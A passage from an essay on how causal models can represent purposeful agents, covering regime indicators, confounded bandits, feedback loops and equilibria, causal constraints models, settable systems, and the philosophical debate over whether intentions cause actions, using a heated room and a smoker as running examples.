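In a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an agent's choice need not be an intervention in the technical sense. If the variables in the model fully determine what a robot does, there is no outside input, but the robot still faces a decision. An outside input may also have nothing to do with the agent. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in someone's muscles could make their hand reach for one box, independently of everything else in the model. The fluctuations would count as an intervention, but the person has no control over them, and they don't respond to what the person believes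 or wants. The heater model has the same problem, because U_H covers both the person's decisions and a faulty switch without distinguishing between them.

Schwarz also discusses an argument by the philosopher Reuben Stern, which shows that outside inputs can lose their independence for an agent who does not know the probabilities. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, an intervention I and an outcome O each have probability 0.9, and under the second, each has probability 0.1. Both hypotheses treat I and O as independent. The agent's probability for O is 0.5, but given I it rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because I is evidence for the first hypothesis. Pooling the two hypotheses creates a correlation, just as pooling men and women did in Yule's example. An agent who conditioned on the intervention would therefore act on a spurious correlation. Stern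 proposes calculating expected utility separately under each hypothesis and then averaging. Schwarz accepts this, but argues that once the hypotheses are specific enough, for example about what is already in the box, the notion of an intervention becomes redundant.

The statistician Philip Dawid keeps choices outside the probability model more thoroughly. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) considers someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. The decision is a variable without a probability distribution, because that person will choose its value. Dawid uses a *regime indicator*, F, to connect the decision with data about other people. For the heater, F = 1 means that someone has imposed the setting "on", F = 0 means that someone has imposed "off", and F = ∅ means that the setting is left to "some uncontrolled external source". The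 researcher observes the third regime and wants to know about the first two. The researcher can use the observed data for this if the temperature, given the heater's setting, has the same distribution in all three regimes.

Dawid does include purpose in this approach. He writes that when he seriously contemplates an action, "my purpose is to bring about some desired outcome", and he expresses this as a loss function on outcomes. For the heater, let the loss be the distance of the temperature from 1. A person who can't see the weather expects a loss of 0.25 with the heater on and 0.75 with it off, and should leave it on. Someone who knows the weather can reduce the loss to zero by following the rule H = 1 − W, which is exactly the behaviour in the data. But this calculation requires a known goal, and the researcher with the table is trying to work out from the acts whether there was one. The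 people who produced the table belong to the regime F = ∅, and Dawid doesn't analyse what they were trying to do.

Dawid considers whether people's choices of treatment carry information about the outcome. He distinguishes the treatment a person was going to receive (the intention to treat) from the treatment actually applied. He calls the assignment *ignorable* if, under each applied treatment, the outcome does not depend on which treatment was intended. Headaches that start in the evening tend to last longer, so if the people who take aspirin mostly have evening headaches, the assignment is not ignorable and aspirin looks less effective than it is.

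Ignorability fails completely in the heated room. If a researcher forces the heater off, the temperature is 0 on days when the person intended to heat the room and 1 on days when the person did not. The researcher can't detect this from ordinary records, because intention and setting match on every recorded day. Dawid notes that such data cannot test ignorability. The best reason for assuming ignorability is that a randomising device chose the treatment.

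Dawid uses the intended treatment mainly to justify simpler graphs without it. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that these graphs cannot express the effect of treatment on the treated. For the heater, this effect is the difference that heating made on the days when the person chose to heat. Someone who wants to learn from people's choices needs to keep the intended treatment in the model.

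### Inclination as evidence about hidden causes

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show how much an agent can gain from its own inclination. They imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking together determine which machine the gambler is drawn to, though gamblers don't know this. All four combinations are equally common. The casino has noticed the pattern, and its machines sense whether the gambler is drunk and adjust their odds:

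| Gambler | Machine blinking | Drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | no | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober | yes | M2 | 10% | 50% |
| drunk | no | M2 | 20% | 40% |
| drunk | yes | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. State inspectors test this by sending randomly chosen players to randomly chosen machines, and they find a rate of exactly 30 per cent on each. But gamblers who follow their inclination win only 15 per cent of the time on either machine. Neither the observations nor the randomised trial gives a reason to prefer one machine. In simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, standard bandit algorithms, which try out options with unknown payouts and gradually favour the best, also chose no better than a coin flip.

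A gambler who always does the opposite of what he feels like doing wins 45 per cent of the time. He doesn't need to know that he is drunk or that the lights matter, because his inclination already reflects both. Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a general rule, the *regret decision criterion*. An agent inclined towards x should choose the action a that maximises

E(Y_{X=a} | X = x),

which is the expected payout of doing a for someone who was about to do x. If a and x are the same, watching ordinary gamblers is enough to estimate it. If they differ and there are only two machines, the rates for ordinary gamblers and for the randomised trial determine it together. Half of the players whom the inspectors send to M1 would have chosen it anyway and win 15 per cent of the time, so the other half must win 45 per cent of the time to bring the average to 30. With more machines, the two rates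 are generally not enough. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose a method that doesn't depend on the number of machines: interrupt players who are about to choose, record what they were going to do, and assign them a machine at random. In Dawid's terms, x is the intended treatment and a the applied one. Dawid himself would not call the quantity counterfactual, since at the time of deciding the gambler has not yet done anything.

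To test the rule, Bareinboim and colleagues added it to Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that draws a plausible payout for each option from its current estimates and picks the highest. They measured regret, the winnings lost compared with a player who can see the hidden causes, over 1,000 rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling averaged a regret of about 150. Adding the inclination as an input reduced this to 11, and the full method, which also uses the observations of ordinary gamblers, reduced it to 0.9, so most of the improvement came from recording the inclination.

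In a second casino, gamblers who follow their inclination win more often on M1 (40 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent on M2), but in a randomised trial M2 is slightly better (37.5 per cent against 35). Both comparisons are misleading for individual players, who should again do the opposite of what they are inclined to do. Those drawn to M1 win 60 per cent of the time on M2, and those drawn to M2 win 30 per cent of the time on M1. Using the inclination as an input reduced regret from about 84 to 13, and the full method reduced it to 5.

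Researchers are still developing the idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the full method keeps a separate estimate for each pair of inclination and action, and that observational data can fill in only the pairs where the two agree. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the rule to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the situation the agent faces next. It is less clear how often anyone needs the method. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) grants that the worry behind the casino example is mathematically warranted, but considers it reasonable for people to assume that adversaries like the casino's owners, who designed the machines to punish inclinations, are rare. Another example in the paper by Bareinboim and colleagues involves no adversary. In it, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients who would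 recover anyway, though the doctors' inclination may be a less reliable guide than the gamblers'.

The rule also works for the heater, but there it gives the opposite advice, which is to follow the inclination. If the desired outcome is a comfortable room, a person inclined to heat gets it by heating, and a person inclined not to heat gets it by leaving the heater off. An observer without a thermometer could even take the person's hand moving towards the switch as a sign that the room would otherwise be cold. But the rule takes the inclination as given, so it works for both a drunk drawn to a machine for no reason and a person who wants to be warm, without needing to explain what either of them wants.

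### Where Compagno and Zennaro are too harsh

Compagno and Zennaro conclude that treating the agent as outside noise fails five of their seven requirements. That is fair for the version that matches frequencies, but they name nobody who advocates that version. They also concede in passing that semi-Markovian models might repair some of the failures, but they leave this out of their summary table.

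The concession matters most for explaining data, because once the modeller has drawn the double-headed arrow, the table of weather, temperature and heater no longer violates any independence that the graph implies. Compagno and Zennaro accept this as an explanation when the modeller adds an intention variable to the graph, so they should also accept it when the modeller draws the arrow.

It is less clear whether this approach meets the causal grounding requirement. A hidden common cause changes only the joint distribution of the inputs, not the three equations for the room. This keeps the people separate from the physics, as required, and new occupants need only a new distribution. However, the modeller has to fit each distribution to data and cannot derive it from what the occupants want. After the owner seals the windows, the model still predicts that the heater will run in bad weather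 until someone fits a new distribution.

Regime indicators also deserve more credit than they get. Compagno and Zennaro list Dawid's approach among proposals that represent the intention as an endogenous variable, but Dawid gives the decision no causes and no probability distribution. His approach distinguishes what happens when a researcher intervenes from what happens otherwise, which is a large part of the purpose of causal grounding, and his loss function explicitly represents the decision-maker's goal.

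They are right, however, that the agentless model cannot discriminate between intentions. It wrongly predicts that people who smoke for pleasure will keep smoking when the pleasure is gone. Correlating U_S with the inputs for pleasure and lung damage does not correct this, because intervening on pleasure or damage does not change any of the inputs.

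## Adding the intention as a variable inside the model

The random inputs of a model do not respond to anything in it, so no choice of inputs will make a smoker quit when the pleasure stops. An endogenous variable can respond. In the approach that Compagno and Zennaro describe as the more common one, the modeller therefore adds a variable I for the agent's intention. The person in the heated room checks the temperature and then decides about the heater, so one arrow runs from T to I and another from I to H. Since the heater also warms the room, the arrows form a loop:

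T → I → H → T

Whether the equations still have a solution depends on the rule the person follows.

### A heater that is either on or off

Suppose the person wants the heater on whenever the temperature is below 0.5. Then I = 1 if T < 0.5 and I = 0 otherwise. The other equations are H = I and, without the tiny noise term, T = W + H.

In mild weather (W = 1), the temperature is at least 1 whatever the heater does, so the only solution is H = 0 and T = 1. In bad weather (W = 0), there is no solution, as with the mechanism change do(H = g(T)), because a cold room turns the heater on, which warms the room and turns the heater off again.

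A thermostat with this rule would keep switching the heater on and off, so in a sense it is correct that there is no solution. But in the researcher's table the heater is on and the room is comfortable on every day of bad weather, so the person who produced the table must have been following a different rule.

The smoking example can have the opposite problem. Suppose the agent smokes if the pleasure P is above 1.25, where P = 0.5S + 1 + U_P as before. When U_P is 0, smoking gives a pleasure of 1.5, so the agent smokes, and not smoking gives 1, so the agent doesn't smoke. Both are solutions, so the model does not determine whether the agent smokes. The same happens whenever U_P lies between −0.25 and 0.25, which is about a fifth of the time.

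Even so, this model correctly predicts the behavior that the standard model got wrong. The agent quits if cigarettes stop giving pleasure, do(P = 0), but keeps smoking if they stop causing lung damage, do(D = 0), because no arrow runs from D to I. An intention variable can therefore distinguish an agent who smokes for pleasure from one who smokes for the damage.

### A heater with adjustable power

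Now give the heater a dial, so that H can be any number from 0 to 1, and let the person turn it up in proportion to how far the temperature is below 1:

H = k(1 − T)

The number k, which engineers call the gain, measures how strongly the person reacts. Substituting T = W + H and solving gives

T = (W + k)/(1 + k) and H = k(1 − W)/(1 + k).

With k = 9, the heater runs at 0.9 in bad weather and the temperature is 0.9. In mild weather, the heater is off and the temperature is 1. The model has exactly one solution for each kind of weather, even though its graph contains the same loop as before.

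A higher gain brings the room closer to the target in bad weather:

| Gain k | Heater power | Temperature | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With gain k, the shortfall is 1/(1 + k), so no finite gain removes it. The heater's power is k times the shortfall, so the heater would turn off if the shortfall disappeared.

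*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) makes the same point about the Watt governor, a device that regulated steam engines. Two metal balls on hinged arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which closes a valve and reduces the steam. The engine runs slightly slower under a heavier load, although textbooks usually describe the governor as keeping the speed constant. If the speed were constant, the arms would always hang at the same angle, and the valve could not let in more steam for a heavier load. According to Weinberger, engineers did not build controllers that could hold a quantity exactly constant until the 1920s.

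The arrow from the weather to the heater gave wrong predictions when someone lit a wood stove, and the modeller had to add another arrow for every new source of heat. The loop avoids this because the heater responds to the temperature, so any source of heat reduces its power. If someone lights the stove in bad weather, the temperature is 1 without the heater, and H = 0. The rule needs only one correction. Results below 0 must be treated as 0 and results above 1 as 1, because a heater cannot cool the room or exceed its maximum power. If the owner seals new windows so well that the room is warm in any weather, the equation for T changes and the heater stays off, but the person's rule stays the same.

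### When a model with a loop has a solution

The two heaters illustrate a general theory of models with loops. Bongers and colleagues prove that such a model has a solution exactly when its equations can be solved with probability 1 over the random inputs. The on/off heater fails this test because its equations have no solution in bad weather, which occurs half the time. Formally, the model therefore gives no probability distribution, even though its equations can be solved on mild days.

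If the equations have exactly one solution for almost all inputs, the variables have a single distribution. The adjustable heater meets this condition for every positive gain. It would not meet it at k = −1, which describes a person who turns the heater up as the room gets warmer. The equations then reduce to T = W + T − 1, which every temperature satisfies in mild weather and none satisfies in bad weather.

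A model can pass the test but fail it after an intervention. For an on/off heater in a valley where the weather is always mild, the model's only solution is that the heater stays off. If an engineer makes the weather bad, do(W = 0), the model has no solution. If the engineer also jams the heater on, do(H = 1), there is a solution again, with T = 1.

In an example by Bongers and colleagues, the lost solution depended on one variable compensating for another. Leaving out a part of the model that does not matter here, the equations are

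- X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + X_4 + U_1
- X_3 = −X_4 + U_2
- X_4 = X_2 + U_2

As long as X_3 follows its own equation, it cancels X_4's contribution to X_2, and the equations have a solution. Fixing X_3 at 1 removes this cancellation. Substituting the third equation into the first then gives 0 = X_1 + 1 + U_1 + U_2, which the random inputs almost never satisfy. This problem is likely in regulated systems, where an intervention may disable the part that keeps the system stable.

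Bongers and colleagues therefore define a class of *simple* models, in which every subset of the equations has a unique solution for its own variables, given values for the others. All acyclic models are simple, and so is the adjustable heater with its linear rule and positive gain. A simple model stays simple after any intervention and after the twinning used to produce counterfactuals. The concern that loops might make the equations unsolvable is therefore no reason to reject a simple model.

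### Which independences to expect

Loops also affect the rule for reading independences from a graph. Bongers and colleagues give an example in which two independent variables, X_1 and X_2, influence a loop between X_3 and X_4:

- X_3 = X_1X_4 + U_3
- X_4 = X_2X_3 + U_4

According to d-separation, X_1 and X_2 should be independent given X_3 and X_4. In fact they are dependent.

A weaker rule, σ-separation, replaces d-separation in such cases. One way to apply it is to solve the equations of each loop, which must have a unique solution, and replace the loop with that solution. In the resulting graph, anything that influences one variable in the loop has an arrow to all of them, and d-separation works again. For some models with loops, including linear models with suitable continuous noise, d-separation remains valid without this step.

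In the heated room, solving the loop gives H = 0.9(1 − W), so the new graph contains an arrow from the weather to the heater. This is the extended model W → H, W → T, H → T again, which implies no independences. Observing the three variables therefore cannot show whether the heater responds to the temperature or directly to the weather.

An experiment can distinguish a person who adjusts a heater in response to the room temperature from a heater wired to an outdoor sensor. Suppose an engineer keeps the room cold during mild weather by pumping in chilled air, an intervention written do(T = 0). The person turns the heater to full power, while the heater wired to the outdoor sensor stays off.

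Researchers can also search for graphs with loops. Bongers and colleagues report that several methods designed for acyclic models, including the widely used Fast Causal Inference algorithm, also work for simple models with loops. These methods can detect feedback, but feedback alone does not show that an agent is present.

### When the balance depends on the starting point

The adjustable heater leaves the room at 0.9 in bad weather, but in the researcher's table the room reaches 1. A person could achieve this by turning the dial up little by little for as long as the room is too cold, and down for as long as it is too warm:

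rate of change of H = k(1 − T)

Kennaway's simulated controller follows the same kind of rule. The dial stops moving only when T = 1, and since T = W + H, the heater ends up at H = 1 − W, as in the table. But once the dial has stopped, the rule reduces to T = 1. H does not appear in this equation, so it cannot be the heater's structural equation.

No other equation for H would work, because the same temperature, T = 1, can require two different heater levels. If an engineer holds the room at exactly 1 by other means, the person has no reason to touch the dial, and the heater stays at its starting level, h_0. If nobody interferes, T also ends up at 1, but the heater must be at 1 − W, whatever its starting level.

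Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, proved a theorem of this kind about a basic chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex, which then breaks up into a product and the enzyme. The reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so the concentrations at which it settles depend on the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, at the start. The obvious structural equations set all rates of change to zero. They do not contain the starting amounts, and they have many solutions. Blom and colleagues show that any structural causal model of the four concentrations must use equivalent equations to predict the effects of interventions correctly. Such a model therefore cannot also predict where the undisturbed reaction settles.

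Their alternative is a causal constraints model. Instead of one equation per variable, it has a list of constraints, and each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. For the person with the dial, the constraints would be:

- T = W + H, unless someone sets T
- T = 1, unless someone sets H
- H = h_0, but only if someone sets T and nobody sets H

If nobody intervenes, the constraints on T give H = 1 − W. If an engineer holds the room at 1, the heater stays at h_0. If the engineer holds the room at 0.8, the constraint T = 1 still applies and contradicts the intervention, so the model has no solution. This is correct if the dial has no upper limit, because the person would keep turning it up.

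Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model can always describe the equilibria of a system of differential equations if those equations determine the system's course uniquely under every intervention. Such a model can also correctly show that a system never settles. In a standard predator-prey model, for instance, both populations rise and fall forever, but the corresponding structural equations have a solution in which both stay constant. The main drawback of causal constraints models is that they do not yet have graphs as easy to interpret as those of structural causal models.

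These results give another precise sense in which a structural causal model cannot represent an agent who adjusts a dial until the room is comfortable. The same difficulty arises for enzymes, so it has nothing to do with purpose. It also depends on which interventions the model has to cover. In the chemical example, a structural causal model of the other three concentrations is enough if nobody intervenes on the complex. H = 1 − W likewise describes the person with the dial completely if nobody sets the temperature from outside.

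### Markets and settable systems

Economists have long used loops to describe the results of purposeful behaviour. In a market, the price influences how much people buy and sell, and these quantities influence the price. A model of this kind is a system of simultaneous equations, which all hold at once and must be solved together. Suppose buyers want 10 − P units at price P and sellers offer P units. The two quantities are equal only at a price of 5. If the government fixes the price at 3, buyers want 7 units but sellers offer only 3, so supply no longer equals demand. Blom and colleagues illustrate their constraints with a market in which "supply equals demand" holds unless someone sets the price.

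The market equations summarise what buyers and sellers do but leave out what they want. White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, try to include the decisions themselves. They argue that Pearl's framework has had less influence in economics partly because it is not well suited to optimization, equilibrium and learning. In their extension, the settable system, each variable has two roles. Its *response* is the value that its equation determines, and its *setting* is a value that someone chooses freely and that other variables respond to.

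One of their examples is a program that predicts Y from X with a straight line, α + βX, and minimises the expected squared error. Writing E for an average, the best intercept for a given slope is

α = E(Y) − βE(X),

and the best slope for a given intercept is

β = (E(XY) − αE(X))/E(X²).

If X always has the same nonzero value, every line that passes through the average of Y at that value fits equally well, so the two equations together have infinitely many solutions. Pearl's formal definition of a causal model requires exactly one solution, so it excludes this system. In a settable system, each equation describes how one number responds when the other is fixed, and the modeller need not solve them together. White and Chalak also draw a graph with arrows in both directions between the two numbers, but they explain that it is only two loop-free graphs superimposed.

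This resolves the contradiction in the on/off heater. If someone sets the temperature to 0, the heater turns on. If someone sets the heater to "on", the temperature rises to 1. Both statements are true, even though no pair of values satisfies both equations in bad weather. But the researcher also needs to know what happens when nobody sets either variable.

For this, a settable system needs a governing principle, such as optimization, and a specification of which variables respond jointly. Suppose the principle is that the heater minimises the distance between T and 1, taking into account its own effect on T. The solution is H = 1 − W, which reproduces the table without a loop. After the owner seals the windows, minimising again gives H = 0 in all weather. The heater's function follows from the goal and the physics of the room, so the modeller doesn't have to correct it by hand.

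A settable system of this kind represents a goal more explicitly than the variable I does, but the modeller has to supply the goal, as with Dawid's loss function. A governing principle does not prove that an agent is present, since White and Chalak intend their framework to cover physical systems that minimise energy as well as people who make decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which models several decision-makers at once, describes settable systems as perhaps the most similar earlier work, though it builds on diagrams with special nodes for decisions and utilities.

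### Whether a loop implies backward causation

Compagno and Zennaro object that an arrow from an effect back to the action allows backward causation. Taken literally, T → I → H would mean that how warm the room is in the afternoon determines whether someone turned on the heater that morning.

But feedback like that in Kennaway's controller does not run backwards in time. Bongers and colleagues explain that feedback systems have no loops when followed through time, and that loops appear when a model describes only the equilibrium or approximates the process over time. In the room with the adjustable heater, the heater and temperature stop changing at H = 0.9 and T = 0.9.

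Weinberger uses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open to illustrate the difference between the process and its equilibrium. If someone widens the drain, water flows out faster at first. The falling water level then lowers the pressure until the outflow again equals the inflow from the tap. The size of the drain therefore affects the outflow one minute later but not ten minutes later. The outflows at these two times are different variables, and a model of the equilibrium contains only the later one.

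This reply works only if the system reaches equilibrium. If the person in the heated room reacts strongly to old thermometer readings, the temperature can swing ever more widely instead of settling, even though the equations for T and H have the same solution as before. An intervention can also prevent equilibrium. If someone holds the bath's water level constant by adding water from a bucket, the outflow no longer matches the tap. Some researchers reject equilibrium models because they can fail under such interventions. Weinberger argues that the models are still adequate if they are used only when the system can settle.

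The objection is stronger for agents who plan ahead. Suppose someone hears a forecast of bad weather, turns on the heater before leaving the house, and does not touch it again. The heater's state depends on the temperature they expected, not the temperature the room later reached. A loop through the actual temperature would get the order of events wrong, and it could not be justified as an equilibrium because there would be no feedback during the day. The researcher cannot tell from the table whether the occupant planned ahead or kept adjusting the heater, since both would produce the same rows.

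### Whether the agent becomes just another mechanism

Compagno and Zennaro also object that an intention variable reduces the agent to a mechanism. In their view, the model then no longer distinguishes what the agent does from what the system would do by itself, so it treats data from an undisturbed system the same as data from a system that someone controls.

A theorem by Bongers and colleagues supports part of this objection. If some of a model's equations have a unique solution for their own variables, the modeller can substitute that solution into the other equations and delete those variables. All predictions about the remaining variables stay the same, including those about interventions and counterfactuals. Here, replacing the intention I with 9(1 − T) leaves H = 9(1 − T), an equation that also describes a thermostat. Unless researchers can measure the intention or intervene on it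 separately, for instance by persuading the person to accept a colder room, including it makes no difference to the model's predictions.

The arrow from T to I is also ambiguous. Someone who heats the room to dry the laundry may look at the thermometer because that is easier than feeling every shirt. This person responds to the temperature but wants dry clothes. The arrow shows what the agent responds to, which need not be the goal. Compagno and Zennaro accept that intention variables make both the agent's awareness and its goal explicit, which seems to overstate what the variables show.

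On the other hand, adding an agent need not erase the system without it. The modeller can start from the agentless model, in which H = U_H, and replace this function by H = 9(1 − T). That is a mechanism change, although not a well-behaved one, because it adds an arrow. The agentless model remains available for separate testing, and other replacements can represent agents with other goals or other policy variables. The modeller can even combine the two cases with a variable A that is 1 when somebody is at home and 0 when the house is empty:

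H = A × 9(1 − T) + (1 − A) × U_H

Data from days with A = 0 then describe the room without the agent, and data from days with A = 1 describe the room with the agent. The variable A serves much the same purpose as Dawid's regime indicator, and it meets the requirement of causal grounding, which Compagno and Zennaro say intention variables fail. The loop is then the only fault left on their list. Their deeper disagreement is philosophical, as they object to treating the intention as a cause of the action.

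## Whether an intention is a cause of the action

Compagno and Zennaro trace the faults of intention variables to a single mistake, treating an intention as a cause. They cite Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) started a dispute that philosophers have not settled.

### Anscombe's question "why?"

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. He is pumping to fill the water supply of a house, and he is filling it to poison the people inside, members of a government he wants to remove. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) explains that each answer describes the same action again in a wider context, so the reason for an action is a further description of it. The answer also has to make sense as a way of bringing something about, so "to fetch my camera" is not a reason for going upstairs if the speaker knows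 the camera is in the basement.

On this view, we call behaviour intentional when this kind of "why?" applies to it. Compagno contrasts this with a boulder that rolls past a tree. The boulder has missed the tree but has not failed to hit it, because a purely causal description cannot include trying or failing.

Anscombe also argued that an intention is not something separate that we add to behaviour. Someone who chops vegetables on a soapy board means to make a salad but not to put soap in it, so the same action is intentional under one description and not under the other. If a separate intention selected the description, she argued, it could select any description, and a person could chop vegetables as part of commuting to work or enlisting in the army. Millgram finds this argument unconvincing on its own. On what he says is still the standard view, held by philosophers such as Michael Bratman,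 an intention is a mental state that directs the action, and a state that directs the chopping of vegetables cannot have just any content.

### Davidson and deviant causal chains

Donald Davidson gave the classic argument for the causal view in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. Suppose an office worker enjoys smoking and also likes the breaks that come with it. Either would be a reason to go outside with a cigarette, but today he may be acting only on his enjoyment of smoking. Davidson argued that the reason the worker acts on is the one that causes the action. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that contains the same idea: a person acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the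 act might bring it about, and act *because of* that belief.

The difficulty is that a reason can cause behaviour without making it intentional. In Davidson's own example, a climber holding a companion on a rope wants to save himself and knows he could do so by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His wish and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. In a similar case by Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains.

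Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that their account handles both cases. They count an action as intended only if the agent expected it to be at least as good as every alternative, and Louis had no reason to expect anything good from hitting a stranger. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, also point out that Louis did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle. But this reply fails if Louis recognises his uncle a second before he loses control, because he is then in the climber's position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the climber had no alternative by the time he let go, and that an action without alternatives is not intended. This verdict is right, but the modeller can reach it only by already knowing that the climber had lost control of his hand.

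John Searle's diagnosis, which Compagno quotes, seems better. In such cases, either the content of the intention does not cause the movement, or the connection is too irregular for anyone to rely on in planning. The climber's grip fails because he is upset, and it would have failed even if he had realised at that moment that letting go would not save him. Someone letting go on purpose would hold on after realising this. A causal graph does not show this difference, since in both cases the arrows run from the climber's wish, through some inner state, to his hand opening.

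Compagno sets deviant cases aside. He argues that we understand actions through general regularities, and that a model fitted to extreme outliers predicts future behaviour badly. This is sensible advice for a researcher modelling heater records, but it doesn't explain what makes one of the office worker's reasons the one he acted on.

### Letting things happen and making them happen

In passages that Compagno quotes, Georg Henrik von Wright describes acting as interfering with the course of the world, so that something comes true that would otherwise not have. An agent makes things happen, while an observer lets them happen, and nobody can do both with the same thing on the same occasion. Every action therefore involves an implicit comparison with what would have happened without the agent. The person in the heated room lets the room be warm on mild days and makes it warm on days of bad weather.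 The thermometer shows the same temperature on both kinds of day, but in bad weather it would have shown a lower one if nobody had touched the heater.

Intention depends on the baseline the agent expects, which may differ from the real one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case by Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith, but in some versions Jones does not know about Black. Smith would have died either way, but Jones still intended to kill him.

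Von Wright also defined causes in terms of action: p is a cause of q if we could bring about q by doing p, or prevent q by suppressing p. Actions can still have causes under this definition, although explaining actions by causes may seem circular when causes are themselves defined in terms of action. For example, if an advertising campaign could bring about more heating by making people want warmer rooms, then wanting a warm room would be a cause of heating.

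### Compagno's two arguments

Compagno gives two arguments that an intention is not a cause. The first is that causal influence runs only from causes to effects. The pleasure of smoking is an effect of smoking, so it cannot influence whether the agent smokes, yet the agent smokes for that pleasure. The second is that a cause brings about all its effects without selecting among them. An agent intends only some of an action's effects, and Compagno asks how an intention could select them if it were an ordinary cause.

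A causalist can answer that an earlier state representing the pleasure causes the smoking. According to the lecture slides *instrumental action*, the standard answer is that an action is directed to the outcome specified by the intention that caused it.

This deals with the first argument, because the expectation of pleasure exists before the agent lights the cigarette. It also covers cases where the effect never occurs. Someone who unknowingly lights a cigarette without nicotine may still be smoking for pleasure, even though there is no pleasure to influence anything. Compagno says that if a person performs magical rites to stay healthy, the intention would be unobservable because the rites have no real effect on health. That seems wrong, because the rites themselves are observable, and the person might give them up after finding a doctor they trusted.

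Compagno tries to avoid backward causation by distinguishing an event from an act. Whether the stove is hot does not depend on the water in the pot, but the act of turning the stove on does, in the sense that the agent does it to boil the water. He also gives the example that someone who had no wish to be healthy would eat badly. He uses "want" to mark one of the action's effects, not to name a further event, so he rejects reading this as an ordinary causal statement about an earlier state of wanting. But if the person would have eaten differently without the want, then presumably something about them would have been different before the meal.

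The second argument does not distinguish what an intention causes from what it is about. The intention to smoke for pleasure causes smoking, and through smoking it causes both pleasure and lung damage. It doesn't need to select its effects, because only the pleasure is part of its content. Logicians need the same distinction. According to the abstract of *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a logic in which people intend everything that follows from what they intend cannot separate intended consequences from side effects.

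Neither argument shows that intentions are not causes. The second does support the narrower conclusion that we could not tell what an intention was about even from a complete list of its effects.

### A goal that precedes the act

The causalist's reply fits into a graph without a loop. A goal node G comes before smoking, and smoking has its two usual effects:

- G → S
- S → P
- S → D

An intention variable creates a loop if it depends on the current state of the goal variable, but G does not depend on the pleasure that the cigarette will produce. In the simplest version, G is 1 if the agent has the goal and 0 otherwise, and smoking is given by S = G. The same graph and equation would describe an agent who smoked in order to damage their lungs, so the content of the goal still has to affect what the agent does.

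Two weights and two beliefs are enough for this. Let G consist of the values g_P and g_D that the agent places on an extra unit of pleasure and of damage. Let b_P and b_D be the amounts of each that the agent believes smoking will add. These beliefs are further nodes with arrows into S, and the rule is

S = 1 if g_P × b_P + g_D × b_D > 0, and S = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the weights are 10 for pleasure and −10 for damage, and the agent correctly believes that smoking adds 0.5 to pleasure and 0.3 to damage. Smoking is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the agent smokes. The table shows what happens if the agent learns that the cigarettes have changed.

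| Cigarettes | b_P | b_D | Value of smoking | Agent smokes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | yes |
| no pleasure | 0 | 0.3 | 0 − 3 = −3 | no |
| no damage | 0.5 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | yes |

This is an ordinary acyclic structural causal model, and it reproduces the behaviour that Compagno takes to show that someone smokes for pleasure. An agent with weights 0 and 10, who wants only the damage, would instead quit when the cigarettes became harmless.

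The model also covers an agent who doesn't know about the change. If someone secretly takes away the pleasure, do(P = 0), the agent's belief stays at 0.5 and the agent smokes as before. A real smoker would presumably do the same, at least for the first cigarette.

But nothing in the model explains why b_P is a belief about *pleasure*. In the equations it is just a number in the rule for S. If the manufacturer took the pleasure out of the cigarettes, b_P would stay at 0.5 until the modeller changed it or added a way for the agent to find out.

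Philosophers who regard intentions as mental states usually identify them by their functional role, that is, by what causes them and what they cause. On this view, b_P is a belief about pleasure because it tends to vary with the real effect of smoking on pleasure, and because the agent smokes or quits depending on its value. The content of the goal thus consists of what the agent would do in various circumstances. Several authors define intention directly by comparing such circumstances, without a node for it.

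### Defining intention by a comparison

According to Anscombe, you can contradict an intention to do P for the sake of Q by saying either that Q "won't happen, even if you do P" or that "it will happen whether you do P or not". In both cases, doing P makes no difference to Q, so doing it for that purpose is pointless.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn the second into a formal test. Their causal model contains the agent's action and its possible outcomes but no intention, and the agent's probabilities and utilities are specified separately. To test whether the agent intends to affect an outcome, they hold that outcome at the value the action would have given it and check whether some alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent.

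For the smoker, let the pleasure be worth 5 and the damage −3, as in the example with weights and beliefs:

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 |
| pleasure | 2 | 5 |
| damage | 2 | −3 |
| pleasure and damage | 2 | 2 |

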